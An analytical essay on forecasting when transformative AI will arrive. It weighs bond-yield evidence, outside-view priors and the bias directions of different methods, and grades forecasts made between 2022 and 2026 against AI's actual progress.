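In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether news about AI affects bonds by tracking US government bond yields around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, but they fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower through the end of the period. Inflation-linked and corporate bonds gave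 similar results.

Andrews and Farboodi's model allows two explanations, which may both apply. The average release may have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or it may have lowered the growth they expected. Bond yields can't show whether investors had extinction or abundance in mind, because savings would be useless in either case. On this reading, investors took transformative AI seriously, but the average release made it seem a little less likely or less beneficial for growth.

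That conclusion depends on the release dates being effectively unrelated to other news. Fifteen periods of 30 trading days would cover about nine-tenths of the two years if none overlapped, so other news could easily have moved yields during them. Three of the releases also came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when yields were falling because investors had begun to expect cuts in official interest rates. The study ends in 2024, so it can't show how investors reacted to the faster AI progress of 2026.

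Bond prices are therefore weak evidence against the early dates. They suggest that in 2023 most investors weren't confident of transformative AI by the 2040s, while many AI forecasters gave it about even odds. But those investors may not have thought about it. Forecasters have also since moved to much earlier dates, and we would have to compare those with the interest rates of late 2026.

### Should a weak prior count against detailed evidence?

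Davidson's prior gives the date furthest from the AI-based ones. In its calendar-year version, with f at 1/300 and 70 failures so far, the chance of general AI doesn't reach 50% until about 2395. But the prior leaves out test results, scaling laws and researchers' opinions, so its late date doesn't mean Davidson found that evidence unconvincing.

The prior determines how strong the other evidence has to be. Davidson's published estimate for 2060 is 13%, or odds of about 1 to 7, so the other evidence has to favour arrival by 2060 by a factor of about 7 to raise the probability to 50%. For 2036, starting from 4.6%, the required factor is about 21. For 2030, the calendar-year version gives about 1%, and the required factor is about 90.

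In the earlier example with five methods, each independent yes multiplied the odds by 7/3. Three would be more than enough for 2060, but 2030 would take more than five. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.6, all five together multiply the odds by only about 3.6, which raises the probability for 2060 from 13% to about 35% and the probability for 2036 from 4.6% to about 15%. Whether the other methods are independent therefore matters to a reader who starts from this prior, especially for the earliest dates.

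Epoch AI's staff instead averaged the prior with a detailed forecast. One staff member gave half the weight to Davidson's prior and 42% to the biological anchors, which implies about a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Another gave them 8% and 83%, which implies about 41%. Averaging makes sense if the weight on a detailed model is the chance that the model is sound, and the prior is what the forecaster would believe otherwise. The prior then counts against the model only as far as the forecaster distrusts it. But if the detailed forecast already allows for how rarely ambitious projects succeed quickly, averaging it with the prior counts that reason for doubt twice.

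Davidson also described when a forecaster can do without such a prior. Someone predicting when a chip will hold a given number of transistors can calculate the date from the current number and how fast it is rising, so the history of other inventions adds almost nothing. Forecasters can measure AI progress in a similar way with METR's time horizons, but they have not agreed on what level of performance would be enough. Until they can specify that level, the prior remains relevant to how confident they should be.

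## In which direction does each method err?

An outside-view prior leaves out everything AI has achieved, so its date may well be too late. The head of an AI company who needs investors has a reason to give a date that is too early. Forecasters can learn more from agreement between two methods if they know in which direction each tends to err.

Suppose one method gives dates *a* years too early and another gives dates *b* years too late. Ignoring random error, their dates differ by *a* + *b*. If both give 2045, both biases must be zero, and 2045 is right. If they give 2035 and 2050, the right date lies in between. But if both methods are late, their dates differ only by the difference between their biases. They could both give 2045 because each is two years late or because each is twenty years late, and we couldn't tell which from the match.

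Using methods with opposite biases to bound a date in this way is called bracketing, and random error weakens it. If each method has a typical random error of 10 years, two methods with no bias land within five years of each other about 28% of the time. Two methods with opposite biases of 10 years each do so about 11% of the time. A close match is therefore about 2.6 times as likely with the unbiased pair, which makes it useful evidence but far from proof.

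According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors in Cotra's biological anchors model roughly cancelled out, but her errors about growth all made the forecast date later.

### What makes a date too early or too late

Each method has possible biases in both directions.

| Method | What can make its date too early | What can make its date too late |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-based models | Enough computation may not be sufficient to build the AI or put it to use | Algorithms may improve faster than expected, and AI may speed up research |
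| Benchmark extrapolation | Tests leave out messy work, and companies tune models to them | A steady trend line misses acceleration |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Optimists may be more likely to answer, and respondents may overlook the hardest tasks | Respondents may not have followed recent results or thought much about forecasting |
| Platforms and superforecasters | AI enthusiasts may choose to take part, and a fairly weak AI may satisfy a question's wording | Expecting little change works well on most other questions |
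| Interest rates | Heavy government borrowing can raise rates and look like optimism about AI | Investors may not have thought about AI, or may be saving as a precaution |
| Outside-view priors | The starting chance may be too high if people forget failed projects | Recent progress doesn't count |
| Company leaders | Optimism attracts money and staff | Leaders may keep unreleased results secret |

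Messy work visibly affected forecasts in 2025. Companies had trained models to reason on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that people in the industry hoped these gains would spread to work that is harder to check, as gains from earlier training in following instructions had. Over the year, it became clear that they weren't spreading as far. Anyone who had treated test scores as a measure of general ability would have expected too much. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel. Real AI research, by contrast, can involve millions of lines of code.

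The table doesn't show how strong each bias is, and a plausible guess about its direction can be wrong. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may contain too many optimists, but surveyed researchers turned out to be far too pessimistic about mathematics. Forecasts that people can now check give better evidence.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

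The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to resolve, four of which were about AI's results on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
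| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts, but they overestimated climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

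The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their better results on AI may reflect specialists' confidence in their field rather than a better understanding of it.

The institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, has a similar record on AI. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's and with a survey of 421 people who forecast, around the start of 2025, what AI would achieve by the end of that year.

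| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, late 2025 | Score on hard coding problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
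| Panel superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Survey of 421 people | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey of 421 people | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey of 421 people | SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
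| Survey of 421 people | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Survey of 421 people | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey of 421 people | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The coding result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the score of 33%, but a note on the results adds that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, when the experts' forecast amounted to about two, so they missed by three problems. (The score already equalled their median forecast for the end of 2030.)

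The survey of 421 people was much more accurate. On the five tests, its median forecast was nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. The respondents came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. On FrontierMath, they correctly predicted a score of about 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting more than half a year after them, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Both groups were forecasting the same test, so a lack of good data about it can't explain the panel's low forecasts. But the survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, so they weren't simply better informed about AI in general.

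Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates the right figure was $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it actually grew about 4.8-fold.

### Forecasts for a famous mathematics problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd recounts that in December 2024, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. (A foundation chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million-dollar prize for each.) The previous year's survey had given 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

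A median of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of success every year, and a 50% chance within 30 years, would have put the chance within 21 months at about 4%. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Researchers in 2023 had expected AI to need 22 years just to prove theorems that top journals would publish, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

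The expert panel's forecasts were closer but also too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Google DeepMind had already indicated that it was close to solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that panellists with low forecasts either ignored or dismissed this. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

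It is usually sensible to discount a company's claims about its own progress, because a motive to exaggerate makes them weaker evidence. That motive doesn't make them evidence of the opposite, though, and a forecaster who ignored DeepMind's statement entirely lost real information about unreleased work.

### Who expected too much?

Company leaders were the main group to expect AI too soon, though in Todd's comparison usually by no more than a year. They look much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had settled five well-known predictions, four of them as missed. Three of the misses were predictions for 2025 by company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. But the site selects "the loudest public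 predictions", and so the boldest ones. It also marks a prediction as missed whether it was a few months or several decades early.

*AI 2027* also described faster progress than happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June, a valuation that OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

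Averaging the predictions by category gave a pace of 58% to 66% of the scenario's. Counting each prediction equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, which had grown mostly on schedule. By August 2026, the estimated pace was 70% to 90%. At 75%, the 16 months since publication had covered 12 months of the scenario, so events were about four months behind it. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

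Four months is a small error next to the researchers' error on mathematics, and it may not mean that the AI Futures Project's medians were too early. *AI 2027* described a single most likely course of events. Most timelines have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely date before the median, so even a good forecaster's most likely scenario should usually predict events too early.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Respondents to the survey of 421 people expected too much public reaction. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive at the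 rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. The revenue figures fit this less well, since customers were paying much more than either group expected.

### Why were most groups too slow?

The panel's time-horizon forecasts suggest one reason. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours by the end of December would take about 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every 209 days. That is almost exactly the long-run rate METR had measured for 50% horizons, so the forecast matched an extension of the old trend, but progress had been faster since 2024. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

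The experts also expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, whereas METR's long-run rate would put it in September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, which the experts thought could take up to four years, although they had allowed only about eight months for the previous 1.2. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few experts believed exactly this.

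Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. He also misread benchmark scores. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, he says, the equivalent step from 10% is another doubling, to 20%, not 12%. People who think in percentage points will therefore underestimate the next few steps. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

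Superforecasters may have had a further problem, because they earned their reputation on different questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the 60 on the panel qualified through geopolitical tournaments. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, largely because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. This suggests that such questions reward forecasters for expecting little change, a habit that will serve them badly when a question is about something changing quickly.

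The statistician Nate Silver made a similar mistake about AI's ability to forecast. In a podcast discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, he predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later supported Cowen's estimate.

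### How many separate mistakes were there?

The long list of low forecasts makes the bias look better established than it is, because the results aren't independent. General improvements in language models raised all the tournament scores, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in its survey are quite closely correlated, perhaps because they measure one underlying ability. If the four tournament results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, based on multiplying each group's four probabilities. With a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is about 4 to 1, and if the four results count as only one observation, it is about 3 to 1.

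The panel's errors on coding, mathematics, time horizons and revenue also come from the same burst of progress, so anyone who expected a return to the older, slower trend would have been wrong about all four at once. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasts would have looked sound, and the AI companies would have looked too optimistic.

Forecasts from other periods erred in other directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine decades too soon, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too early on some tasks and too late on others. The evidence was mixed even in 2025, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, before moving them earlier again in 2026. The recent record is therefore good evidence that most groups underestimated AI's abilities between 2022 and 2026, but weaker evidence that they have a lasting tendency to do so.

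### Do opposite biases bracket the date?

Over the 18 months that Todd reviewed, AI's abilities generally arrived later than company leaders predicted and earlier than researchers, superforecasters and the public expected, so the forecasts bracketed the outcome. The leaders' predictions were closer. Somebody who knew in advance which way each group leaned could have forecast better than most of them.

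The same approach gives only a very wide range for the longer-term forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while the panel's superforecasters and experts expect AI to outperform most professionals in 2047 and 2050 respectively. Even if the first forecast is too early, the other two are too late, and the milestones are close enough to compare, the right date could still be almost anywhere in a period of more than twenty years.

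The two methods' dates matched closely in 2021, but both methods seem to have erred in the same direction. Cotra's model assumed that effective compute would grow much more slowly than it did. AI researchers' views could not be inspected, but their later answers about mathematics suggest that they also expected too little progress. If both dates were too late, the five-year gap between them would mean only that they were too late by similar amounts. However, neither date has yet proved wrong, and the researchers' error about mathematics may not extend to work in general.

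### Should forecasters correct for having been late?

The best argument for a correction is that the error has persisted despite warnings, since forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament's forecasters had underestimated AI. Its panel then gave forecasts that were too low for coding in late 2025 and for time horizons in spring 2026.

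The record doesn't show how large the correction should be. The researchers' median wait for the mathematics problem was about 17 times the 21 months that passed before OpenAI's announcement. Applying that ratio to the expert panel's 24-year wait would move its date from 2050 to 2027. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too slow by a factor of four to five, which would give about 2031. *AI 2027* was too fast, and stretching the panel's wait in line with the 75% pace would give 2058. Forecasts of output and employment needed no correction, which would leave the date at 2050. The corrected date could therefore fall between 2027 and 2058, depending on which of these errors the panel's forecast is assumed to most resemble.

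Output and employment may be the closest comparison if the milestone is transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. Test scores and time horizons are more relevant to a milestone such as automated AI research. Even with a relevant measure, short-run accuracy has revealed little about whose long-run forecasts are right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks.

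A correction can also count the same news twice if forecasters have already moved their dates earlier because of their past mistakes. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as next year. The case for a correction is stronger for the panel, which last gave its dates in spring, before OpenAI's announcement about the Millennium Prize problem.

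A cautious correction would allow for both possibilities. The panel's answers imply a slightly less than 20% chance that its milestone will arrive by 2038. If its forecasts are still too late and every wait should be halved, the chance is 40%. Giving the two cases equal weight makes it about 30%. That increase is large enough to matter to a government, but it doesn't make 2038 the new median.

Correcting the cause of an error is safer than moving the forecast date by a fixed amount, because it doesn't require assuming that the next surprise will be in the same direction as the last. A forecaster who reads scores in percentage points can switch to ratios, and one who has assumed the old trend can give more weight to the recent one.

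The tournament will provide a longer-term test in 2030, when its next group of questions resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will be one of the first chances to check whether the forecasters who expected test scores to rise too slowly also expected general AI too late.
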